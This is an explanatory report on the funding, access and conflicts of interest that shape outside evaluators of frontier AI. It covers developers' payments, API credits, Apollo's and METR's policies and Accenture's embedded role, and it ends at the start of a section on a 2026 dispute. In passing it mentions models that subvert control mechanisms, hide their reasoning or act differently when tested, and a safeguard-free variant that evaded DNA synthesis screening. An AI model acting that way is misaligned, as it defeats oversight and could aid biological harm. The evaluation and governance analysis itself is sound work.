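# How dependence on AI developers affects the independence of outside AI evaluators

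## What outside evaluators do and what they need from developers

In outside evaluation of frontier AI, an organisation other than the developer tests a model or examines the safety measures around it. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and their developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An outside evaluator may look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, or for bad conduct, such as lying or taking actions nobody asked for. Developers use the findings when deciding whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and they also cite the findings publicly.

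The company being evaluated holds almost everything the evaluator needs, including the unreleased model, the computers that run it and the records of its training. It usually has some say over what the evaluator may publish, and sometimes it pays the evaluator. Evaluators' independence became a more pressing question in late September 2026, when executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House document that included a pledge to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*). The pledge did not specify who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or how they would report (CNBC, *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026).

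### From invitation to publication

According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), evaluations happen mainly when frontier companies opt in or ask for them, and the companies choose and pay for them. The companies' written commitments leave them similar discretion. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for independent testing if OpenAI deems that a release warrants it, and then "when available and feasible". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, explained such wording in 2025 by saying that developers bring in outsiders at the times and depths most likely to yield a meaningful result. This is reasonable up to a point, since qualified evaluators are scarce and a weak model may not be worth their time, but it also lets developers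 decide when scrutiny is worthwhile.

The two sides then agree on the scope, meaning the list of questions that the evaluator may examine. The scope depends largely on why the developer wants an outside evaluator. The Forum calls the work confirmation when the evaluator re-runs the developer's own tests or reviews their design and reasoning, and robustness work when the evaluator chooses its own methods. In supplementation, outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's internal assessment, which the Forum acknowledges is less about evaluating safety claims. A developer could truthfully describe any of these as third-party assessment.

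The scope of an evaluation can be quite specific. Apollo Research, which studies models' tendency to deceive or evade control, gives an example in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six of its staff are to work inside OpenAI for four months and investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to control them or their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Those four areas exclude other risks, such as biological misuse.

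Evaluators also need access, meaning whatever the developer lets them see or use. The most limited form is the same product that customers get. Pre-release evaluators more often get an unreleased model, perhaps in several versions. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the non-profit SecureBio tested a version representative of the one OpenAI meant to launch and a "railfree" variant, presumably one without the usual safeguards. The difference matters because evaluators can learn little about a model's knowledge of dangerous topics if it refuses every question about them.

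Access rarely went further than this until recently. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluations have given evaluators no view of a developer's live internal systems, which makes it hard to judge whether internal safeguards are adequate. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research objected that outsiders often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, although a model can do damage inside the company months earlier. Apollo and others favour embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the developer for a period with access to some internal systems and staff. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements for such work with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the terms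 fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

Evaluators also need enough time with the model. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model but gave it four, after SecureBio had already cut back the scope of the assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard of minimum working conditions that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

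Evaluators mostly give the model questions or tasks and analyse what it does. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. Others are agentic tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. The launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. In an agentic test on DNA synthesis screening, which is meant to stop people from ordering dangerous genetic material, the railfree variant found a way to evade certain systems. SecureBio added that a malicious actor would find this approach inconvenient to carry out. Unlike a benchmark score, that remark is an expert judgement, and two competent biologists might word it differently.

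Much frontier evaluation depends on judgement. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Evaluators must therefore decide how far to generalise and how much doubt to express, and pressure from a developer can influence those decisions even when nobody would alter a score.

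Developers commonly read a draft of the evaluator's report before publication. They may correct errors or ask for information to be redacted on grounds such as confidentiality. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one contract between a developer and an evaluator barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential material but does not seek approval rights over full reports. Redaction is a problem when a trade secret is also relevant to risk, as information about how well a monitoring system works could be.

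Results then reach the public in two main ways. The developer may summarise them in its system card, the document it publishes with a model to report tests and safeguards, or the evaluator may publish its own report. System card summaries can give little detail about how the evaluator reached its result. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that any evaluation report should include six kinds of context: who the evaluator was, the scope, the method, the resources and access it had, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can at least learn what access it was not given.

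### Kinds of evaluator

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do this work, according to Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes legislation for independent verification bodies and who gave the figure to NPR. Many of the best known are non-profits that specialise in one family of risks. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies how well AI systems can act on their own and the dangers that follow. SecureBio works on biology. Transluce researches AI evaluation, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1.

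For-profit companies do similar work. Irregular specialises in security, and Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. The consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator in September 2026. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to encourage businesses to use Anthropic's products. NPR noted that neither company addressed this connection in its press release.

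Benchmark makers differ slightly from other outside evaluators because they write sets of problems for comparing many models and need not study any one developer in depth. Epoch AI produces the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI. It also does paid research for outside partners, charging at least as much as industry consultants. It invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, and promises to disclose research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry.

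Governments also run evaluators, mainly the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States (CAISI). An international network for AI measurement has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union. Its guidance, NAAIMES (2026), calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. A government institute does not need a developer's fees, but without the legal power to demand an unreleased model, it needs the developer's cooperation much as a non-profit does. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessment still depends on a few developers volunteering to take part, and it mostly covers models' capabilities, leaving the companies' security and governance largely unexamined.

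### Five channels of dependence

Evaluator capture occurs when an evaluator's choices or statements come to serve the developer it examines, whether or not anyone intends this. A developer can influence an evaluator in this way without asking it to say anything untrue. The dependence that could lead to capture comes from payment, API credits, access, the developer's control over publication, and personal or career ties.

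The most familiar form of dependence is payment. In a client-pays model, the developer chooses and pays its evaluator, so it can take the next contract elsewhere if it is displeased. Developers also offer grants. In *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, Anthropic offered to fund outside organisations that build tests of advanced capabilities, because demand for good tests was outrunning supply. Other commercial business, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, can also give an evaluator a reason to keep a developer content. The most likely effect is a narrower evaluation. An evaluator hoping for another contract might propose to test whether a model refuses plain requests for dangerous instructions, but not whether a persistent user could persuade it to comply. If the model refuses the plain requests, the report is accurate, and the omission may look like a sensible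 way to limit the work.

Donors can partly replace developers as a source of funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that philanthropy has helped fill the funding gap but is too unpredictable and too small to support evaluation on the scale required. An evaluator that turns down developers' money may therefore have fewer staff and run fewer tests.

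API credits give evaluators free or subsidised use of a developer's models through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. They matter because evaluators have to try different instructions and tools, and repeat each attempt, to draw out a capability, and every attempt uses computing power. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of independent attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 18% for ten attempts and 98% for two hundred. An evaluator who is reluctant to ask for more credits may stop at ten and report, truthfully, that the model never succeeded. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR acknowledged that free computing and work with unreleased models incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR says it takes no other payment from these companies or their employees.

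Even if every evaluator had ample money, they would still depend on developers for access. An evaluator that studies unreleased models needs developers to keep inviting it, and it cannot buy the same model from someone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The usual effect of this dependence is softer wording. Staff who privately say that a safeguard fails might write that it "would benefit from strengthening", which is also true but which a hurried reader will take for a minor point.

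A developer's control over publication can delay a report until it is too late to affect a launch, even when both sides act in good faith. The developer's lawyers may question a passage, and the release date may pass while the evaluator responds. Every finding in the eventual report could be correct and still not have reached the public or a regulator in time. An evaluator that expects a dispute over a passage may also leave it out of the first draft, so that there is no redaction to disclose.

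Personal and career ties are the hardest to remove, because few places have the relevant expertise. METR has disclosed that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations have close relationships with staff at AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the systems-assurance consultancy Adelard who has also worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers. Such ties make evaluators more likely to leave small problems out of their reports. An evaluator who trusts the engineer responsible for a safeguard may raise a weakness informally, accept a promise to fix it and see no reason to report it. Hoping for a later job at the developer could have the same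 effect.

These mechanisms are plausible, but that doesn't establish how often they operate. Some of the same ties can also improve an evaluation. Credits let evaluators make more attempts, and a friendly engineer may point out a fault that a stranger would have missed.

### Who funds the evaluations in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards for frontier models to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations internally. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, an average of just over two per system card. The same outside evaluators recur from one developer to the next, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate.

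The small number of outside evaluators matters more than the large share of evaluations that developers run themselves. If a handful of organisations supply most of the independent evidence, pressure on one or two of them could affect what the public learns about several companies' models. The large internal share is not in itself a sign of capture, because a developer would test its own model heavily under any system of oversight. An unadjusted count of evaluations also gives a brief check the same weight as a months-long investigation.

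The study also found that the funding comes largely from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The researchers compared this concentration with what would be expected if funders and evaluations were matched at random, and found it significantly greater. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the result doesn't identify the actual cause. A young field that interests few donors would show the same pattern even if developers had no part in it. Concentration still matters for independence, because an evaluator that loses one of its few donors has few other sources of funding apart from the developers.

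The researchers could map only the funding that evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may provide more funding than the map shows. The researchers also started from system cards, which developers write, so they would not have counted an outside evaluation that a developer declined to cite, even if the evaluator had published it in full. A map of funders is also poorly suited to detecting other forms of dependence. An evaluator funded entirely by donations could still depend on a developer for early access to its next model.

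Some evaluators and developers hold that paid work can be independent if the evaluator discloses the arrangement, chooses its own methods and controls its findings. Others hold that evaluators should refuse developers' money and rely on donations or public funds, even if they still need developers to give them access and some free computing. Sceptics reply that an evaluator who works by invitation cannot be independent, whoever pays, because the developer decides who may examine what, and for how long.

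## The case for letting developers pay their evaluators

Supporters of letting developers pay their evaluators mainly point to the cost. Good evaluation takes people with scarce skills and a lot of computing power, and developers have both the money and an immediate need for the results.

Even repeating a developer's own tests is expensive. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The work also requires people who understand both AI systems and the risk in question. A biologist, for example, might have to judge whether a test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology.

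OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example of how a lack of resources can limit outside evaluators. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, by training it further. It ran the experiment itself, saying that few organisations apart from the major developers had the necessary infrastructure, and asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. The reviewers' comments led to changes in the final procedure, but they did not run an experiment of their own. Better-funded evaluators might be able to do so more often.

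Evaluators also compete with developers for staff. Hatheway (2026) wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities cannot match, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. She was arguing against leaving safety testing to those companies, but her figures also support letting evaluators charge developers fees, since an evaluator that cannot offer competitive salaries will keep losing people to the companies it examines.

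Donations are an uncertain way to pay those salaries because a donor's priorities can change, while a developer needs testing with every release. Free evaluations would also raise a question of fairness, since charities would be covering a business cost for companies that, Reuters reports, are seeking trillion-dollar valuations. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluation needs "a viable business model", though he did not say who should pay.

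Companies in other industries already pay their examiners. A listed company pays the accounting firm that audits its books, and manufacturers pay laboratories to test their products. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that every transformative technology eventually gets separate inspectors, auditors and insurers. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill on outside evaluation of developers' safety frameworks, partly because it would create a market for this work. People could then build careers in evaluation without joining a developer.

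The comparison is limited because clients in those industries pay under rules they did not write. Hatheway notes that drug companies conduct clinical trials under a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet requires AI developers to use outside evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard elsewhere, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Accounting is therefore a good precedent for paying examiners where such rules exist, but a weaker one for frontier AI today.

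### Apollo Research's rules on payment

Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (26 November 2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It presents this as the right arrangement until the field matures and other mechanisms look promising. One advantage of a market price is that outsiders can, in principle, compare it with the cost of similar work. A payment far above it would look like a favour, and one far below it would leave donors to cover the difference.

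Apollo attaches four rules to this policy. One is that it does not accept work if its pay depends on the outcome. A developer could not, for example, promise a bonus if Apollo found no sign of deception, or withhold half the fee if it did.

Apollo also refuses miscellaneous grants and investments from any organisation for which it runs evaluations or expects to run them, so a developer can pay it only through contracts for specific work. A developer can enlarge or withdraw a general grant without explanation, and an investment could give the developer a stake in Apollo. Because the rule covers organisations that Apollo expects to evaluate, a developer could not make a generous grant shortly before its first contract.

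Apollo bars anyone it considers to have a financial interest in a developer from taking part in evaluations of that developer. A former employee, for instance, might still own shares that could lose value after a damaging report. The rule covers only financial interests, so it would not obviously exclude a researcher who hopes to work for the developer or has close friends there.

Finally, Apollo turns down work that would lead to its research or results being misrepresented. This could rule out a contract that let a developer quote one reassuring finding and suppress the others. It offers less protection against a narrow scope, because a report on a narrow evaluation can still be accurate.

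Apollo Research's published rules, which cover only part of its internal policy, don't limit how much of its income may come from one developer or commit it to disclosing its fees. In the same document, Apollo promises to help prevent a "race to the bottom" in the quality of evaluations. Developers paying evaluators could start such a race if they hired whoever asked the fewest questions. One evaluator's good rules can't prevent that, because a developer can hire a competitor that doesn't have such rules.

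### OpenAI's offer and the next contract

OpenAI had described its side of the arrangement a week earlier. It offers all its outside assessors compensation, through direct payment, API credits, or both, and says this helps keep the field well funded. Some decline because of their own views on taking such money. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results. Since everyone receives the offer, accepting it does not mark an evaluator as a favourite, and an evaluator that refuses fees can still take part.

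If a developer promises that the current fee won't depend on the results, the evaluator receives the same amount whether it reports a serious danger or none, so it has no direct reason under the contract to soften a finding. Without this promise, a developer could in effect pay for the conclusion it wanted.

Without breaking its promise, OpenAI could pay in full for an unwelcome report and then hire someone else to test its next model. To estimate the resulting incentive for the evaluator, let *V* be the value of the future work it would receive if the relationship continued, *p* the chance that the relationship continues after a welcome report, and *q* the chance after an unwelcome one. The expected cost of delivering the unwelcome report is then (*p* − *q*) × *V*. The formula omits the current fee because the evaluator receives it either way.

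Suppose the current contract is worth $300,000 and the evaluator hopes for three more of the same size, making *V* $900,000. If an unwelcome report would reduce the chance of getting that work from 80% to 50%, its expected cost to the evaluator is $270,000, nearly as much as the fee the promise protects.

These numbers are invented, and a developer that wants frank advice might be just as likely to rehire a critical evaluator. But an evaluator may fear that criticism will hurt its chances even if the developer never threatens it, and that fear can be enough to influence its work. The two may also plan further work before the current work is finished. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Transluce intend to have a follow-on assessment under their November 2026 arrangement.

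OpenAI's promise also leaves it free to decide which evaluators to approach, which questions to pay for and how much to spend on each. For example, it could supply plenty of API credits for tests of biological risk and very few for tests of deception, without making any payment depend on a result.

One argument for letting developers pay is that reputation limits these pressures. Developers commission outside evaluations partly so that other people will believe their safety claims, and a report from an evaluator known to be lenient would not help much. Both the developer and the evaluator therefore have a reason to protect the evaluator's credibility. This argument is strongest where outsiders can detect leniency, as they might if other researchers later tested the released model and got a worse result. It is much weaker when the evaluator avoids a question, because outsiders may never find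 out.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

Anthropic is now paying directly for a much larger project, an embedded evaluation by Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards, including through red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). They will also assess alignment, or how far the models act as people intend.

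Anthropic says that embedded evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. That figure is for investment in capacity, so it can't be used to work out what Anthropic will pay Accenture for its evaluations.

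Anthropic cited the "importance and urgency of this work" as its reason for paying Accenture directly, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It believes funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Until then, it plans to use different funding arrangements with different evaluators, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It is discussing trials in which METR and other organisations would use their own money.

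Accenture does substantial other work with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. Accenture could therefore lose more than the evaluation fee if it displeased Anthropic. A damaging safety report could also make Anthropic's products harder to sell to the businesses that Accenture advises. Anthropic presents Accenture's commercial experience as a qualification, on the grounds that knowing how businesses use AI informs the firm's approach to safety.

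### The open letter and the replies to it

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known pioneers of modern AI. According to The Straits Times, they set three minimum conditions:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
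- The evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with those companies.
- The evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

These conditions allow developers to pay. An evaluator could charge Anthropic a fixed fee and still meet all of them. OpenAI and Apollo also reject payment by results, so the dispute is over other business. "Significant" is open to interpretation, but a joint business group would be hard to call trivial.

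The calculation about the next contract helps explain the signatories' concern. *V* includes the value of future evaluations and of any other business the firm does with the developer, which could be worth many times more than any evaluation fee. In the best-known example, from accounting, Arthur Andersen earned consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose books it audited.

One reply to the objection is Anthropic's argument from urgency. It reasonably explains why Anthropic pays its evaluator directly, since a pooled fund would take time to create, but it does less to explain why the evaluator should be a business partner.

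One argument for letting developers pay their evaluators is the shortage of experts. Large-scale embedded evaluation needs an organisation that can recruit quickly and manage large teams, and most existing evaluators are small. A strict ban on commercial ties might exclude many large consulting firms, because helping clients adopt AI is now a normal part of their business. The ban would then protect independence but leave fewer people to do the work.

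Accenture could also separate the two activities by making Faculty responsible only for the evaluations. This can work if the managers in charge of selling Anthropic's products cannot read draft evaluations or influence the evaluators' pay and promotion. But as NPR noted, neither company's press release addressed the conflict, so the public has little basis for judging whether such barriers exist. Even if they do, Accenture as a whole would still gain or lose from both activities.

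Anthropic also plans to appoint other evaluators, some of which may have different sources of income. One of them might find a problem that Accenture missed, if it examined the same question. METR may be a candidate. It works without fees, but critics, including the former White House AI adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties with Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's unpaid assessment of the model Claude Opus 5.5 was also narrow. According to Tom's Guide, it examined whether the model could speed up AI research and did not cover alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

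### How small fees, many clients and disclosed contracts would change the conflict

The conflict is weaker when the evaluator could survive losing the client. Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year. Losing a developer that provides $500,000 of that would mean some cuts, while losing one that provides $3 million could force the evaluator to close. All income that depends on the developer's goodwill counts, so a small evaluation fee would do little to reduce the conflict if Accenture earned far more from the joint business group. Very low fees would also leave the evaluator unable to hire the people or run the tests that the fees are supposed to fund.

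An evaluator with many clients depends less on any one of them. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture allows for this. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will take on similar work for other developers. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, and an evaluator known for harsh reports might worry about losing several at once.

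Developers' concern for their trade secrets could make it harder for evaluators to gain more clients. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If this applied only to individuals, a large consulting firm could assign a separate team to each developer, while a small non-profit might have enough staff for only one. The restriction would then favour large firms, which are also more likely to have other business with the developers.

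Disclosure doesn't reduce what the evaluator has to lose, but it helps readers decide how much to trust a report. To be useful, it would have to cover the fee, the fee's share of the evaluator's income, the contract's length and terms for ending or renewal, and any other business between the two parties. Over several years, readers could see whether evaluators tended to lose work after critical reports, and researchers could compare evaluations as others have compared sponsored studies in other fields.

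Some existing contracts restrict evaluators from disclosing the contract terms. The sample terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 define confidential information to include the agreement's terms and conditions. An evaluator bound by that wording would need OpenAI's permission to publish the details of its contract.

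## The case for refusing developers' money

METR and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) refuse the kind of fees that Apollo Research charges developers. An evaluator that doesn't charge developers can't lose a paid contract by criticising them. But *V*, the value of the future relationship, stays above zero because both organisations still accept API credits and need developers' cooperation.

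AVERI, the newer of the two, is a non-profit think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier developers. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. Fortune (2026) summed up his idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework".

### What METR and AVERI refuse and accept

METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". Wealthy people often give through intermediaries, and the words "at the direction of" prevent an OpenAI engineer, for example, from asking a family foundation to send METR the money. The ban applies to employees at every level. METR was once open to gifts from employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts came to less than half of its funding.

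METR also takes no compensation for assessing risks, which includes reviewing developers' own risk reports as well as testing their models.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. Other employees may donate, and Brundage lists several current and former ones among AVERI's funders in *The Launch of AVERI*. AVERI probably draws this distinction because an executive can decide what an evaluator gets to see, while an engineer usually can't. But an engineer who owns shares in the company also has a financial interest in its reputation.

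Both organisations accept API credits. METR names Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that have given it access and free tokens. AVERI takes credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

Refusing money doesn't remove conflicts of interest that come from friendships or past jobs, so METR also has a conflict-of-interest policy. It commits to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the report on the relevant assessment. For instance, METR could keep a researcher off an assessment of the company where their partner works. If nobody else had the right expertise, it would have to tell readers about the relationship. Disclosure in the report is more useful than a general statement on a website, because readers see it when they are deciding whether to believe the findings.

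Shares in a former employer can be hard to get rid of. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, once held equity in OpenAI. She writes that she would have sold it sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate it or give it to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. Such a pledge greatly reduces the holder's personal interest but does not end it, because a $100 fall in the value of the shares still costs the holder $20, while the charities lose the other $80.

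### The argument for refusing

METR says that independent funding has been crucial to pursuing the most promising research directions and helps keep the research accurate. The freedom to choose questions may be the more important benefit, since the most likely effect of a client's money is a narrower evaluation. A donor-funded evaluator can study something that no developer has asked about. METR says its supporters made possible its work on the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. The work compares models from across the industry, and no single developer had an obvious reason to commission it.

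Outsiders can also understand a refusal more easily than a fee, which they can't judge without details of the contract. A rule against taking any cash makes most of those details unnecessary. According to MINT Research, Brundage is most confident that an explicit policy is better than drifting towards weak standards and money from the companies under audit. He cites financial auditing as a cautionary example.

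AVERI has another reason to refuse: it wants to help write audit standards. Its staff contributed to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that Brundage considers an early "bronze standard". He wants a more ambitious and detailed "gold standard". If developers paid for that work, they would be funding the people who decide how demanding their own audits should be.

AVERI also gives up less by refusing than a busy evaluator would. Brundage describes it as a research institute that will run pilot audits, such as its unpaid test of a Google model, without trying to become the industry's main auditor. He has suggested funding larger-scale auditing with pooled industry money, or letting developers pay as long as they don't choose the auditor. He therefore objects to developers' control over the money, and doesn't expect charities to pay for everything indefinitely.

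METR has published serious criticism of a developer that gives it free tokens. In a review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the questions' wording and coarseness, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked one way AI could substantially speed up AI research.

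The review is good evidence against the claim that METR approves whatever Anthropic writes. It can't show that refusing fees led METR to its conclusion, because a paid evaluator might have reached the same one. It also can't rule out that METR's criticism was milder elsewhere.

### The donations that make refusal possible

METR can refuse developers' money because it gets a lot from other donors. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. METR plans to use the money to expand its team and research. Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the total doesn't measure METR's annual budget.

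METR's first funding on an institutional scale came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, the conference organisation. METR's general list of supporters, which covers more than the recent commitments, also includes:

- foundations and charitable organisations, among them the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard, Sijbrandij and Astralis foundations
- pooled funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund
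- individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and other donors such as Geoff Ralston, Dylan Field, David Farhi and Steve Newman
- the UK's AI Security Institute.

A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office.

AVERI works on a smaller scale. It had raised $7.5 million by its launch, according to Fortune. Its funders include Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, the AI Underwriting Company and Ralston, who also supports METR. Brundage says no donor provides a majority of the money.

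METR's fundraising suggests that donations can support a serious evaluator, but it doesn't show that they could support the whole field. Anthropic's planned investment in embedded evaluation alone averages at least $200 million a year. Few evaluators are as well known as METR, and the others may have to choose between accepting developers' fees and staying very small.

### Whether API credits are a form of payment

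Credits have a cash value. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 200 times on each of 500 tasks to have a good chance of seeing rare behaviour. At $3 an attempt, the work would cost $300,000, as much as the paid contract in the earlier example. An evaluator that gets those attempts free has $300,000 more to spend elsewhere and would notice the loss if the developer withdrew them.

The comparison with cash has limits. Credits can't pay salaries, and an evaluator with enough donations could do without credits for a released model by paying for access like any other customer. Evaluators also have a good reason to accept credits, because if METR paid full price to test a developer's model, charities' money would go to the company being tested, which would profit from the test.

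That defence applies best to credits for testing the developer's own models. METR also uses free tokens for its research and engineering, so developers subsidise some of its ordinary work. METR calls the tokens "significant", but readers can't tell from that word how their value compares with its donations. An evaluator could reduce this dependence by accepting credits only for testing the provider's own models, paying for all other use, and publishing the value of what it accepts.

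### Dependence on a few donors

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may come to depend on a philanthropist instead. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, published in 2026 by the newsletter Inside the Black Box, traces much of the field's funding to Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly by Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The newsletter estimates that the two have directed about $336 million to AI safety research since 2017, or 30–40% of the tracked funding. Elsewhere it gives the same figure as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011, so the estimate is rough at best. But one unsuccessful applicant, the founder of Coordinal Research, also described "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them."

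Donations can also stop suddenly. Redwood Research had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. It spent $2.9 million in 2024, and its assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years. At its 2024 rate of spending, the remaining assets would last a little over two years. Redwood's tax filing doesn't explain the drop in revenue. A donor may have lost interest, or Redwood may have recorded all of a multi-year grant in 2023. Either way, an organisation with such uneven income has reason to worry about what its largest donors think.

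Some of these donors have ties to the developers. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Coefficient Giving, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The newsletter found no evidence that his job there had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is an observer on its board, according to the newsletter. He also backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and METR has received money on that fund's recommendation. METR would have to turn down $100 from an Anthropic engineer, but it can accept a much larger grant recommended by a fund that an early Anthropic investor backs. AVERI's rule has a similar gap, since it excludes executives but not outside shareholders.

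Funding from an investor doesn't necessarily lead to a favourable report. Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first among the companies it rates, but it has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The high ranking could reflect favouritism or better safety practices, but the falling score makes simple favouritism less likely.

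This problem could grow because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The newsletter estimates that this could come to $37.8 billion. They haven't named recipients. METR's policy would rule out a gift from any founder still working at Anthropic. The policy would be harder to apply if the founders gave to a large independent fund whose managers later chose to support METR.

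### The September 2026 dispute over METR and Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing embedded evaluators inside frontier companies and gave METR as an example. Two days later, Bass (2026), a Substack writer, claimed in a widely read post that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll". Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* spread the claim further without checking whether it was true.

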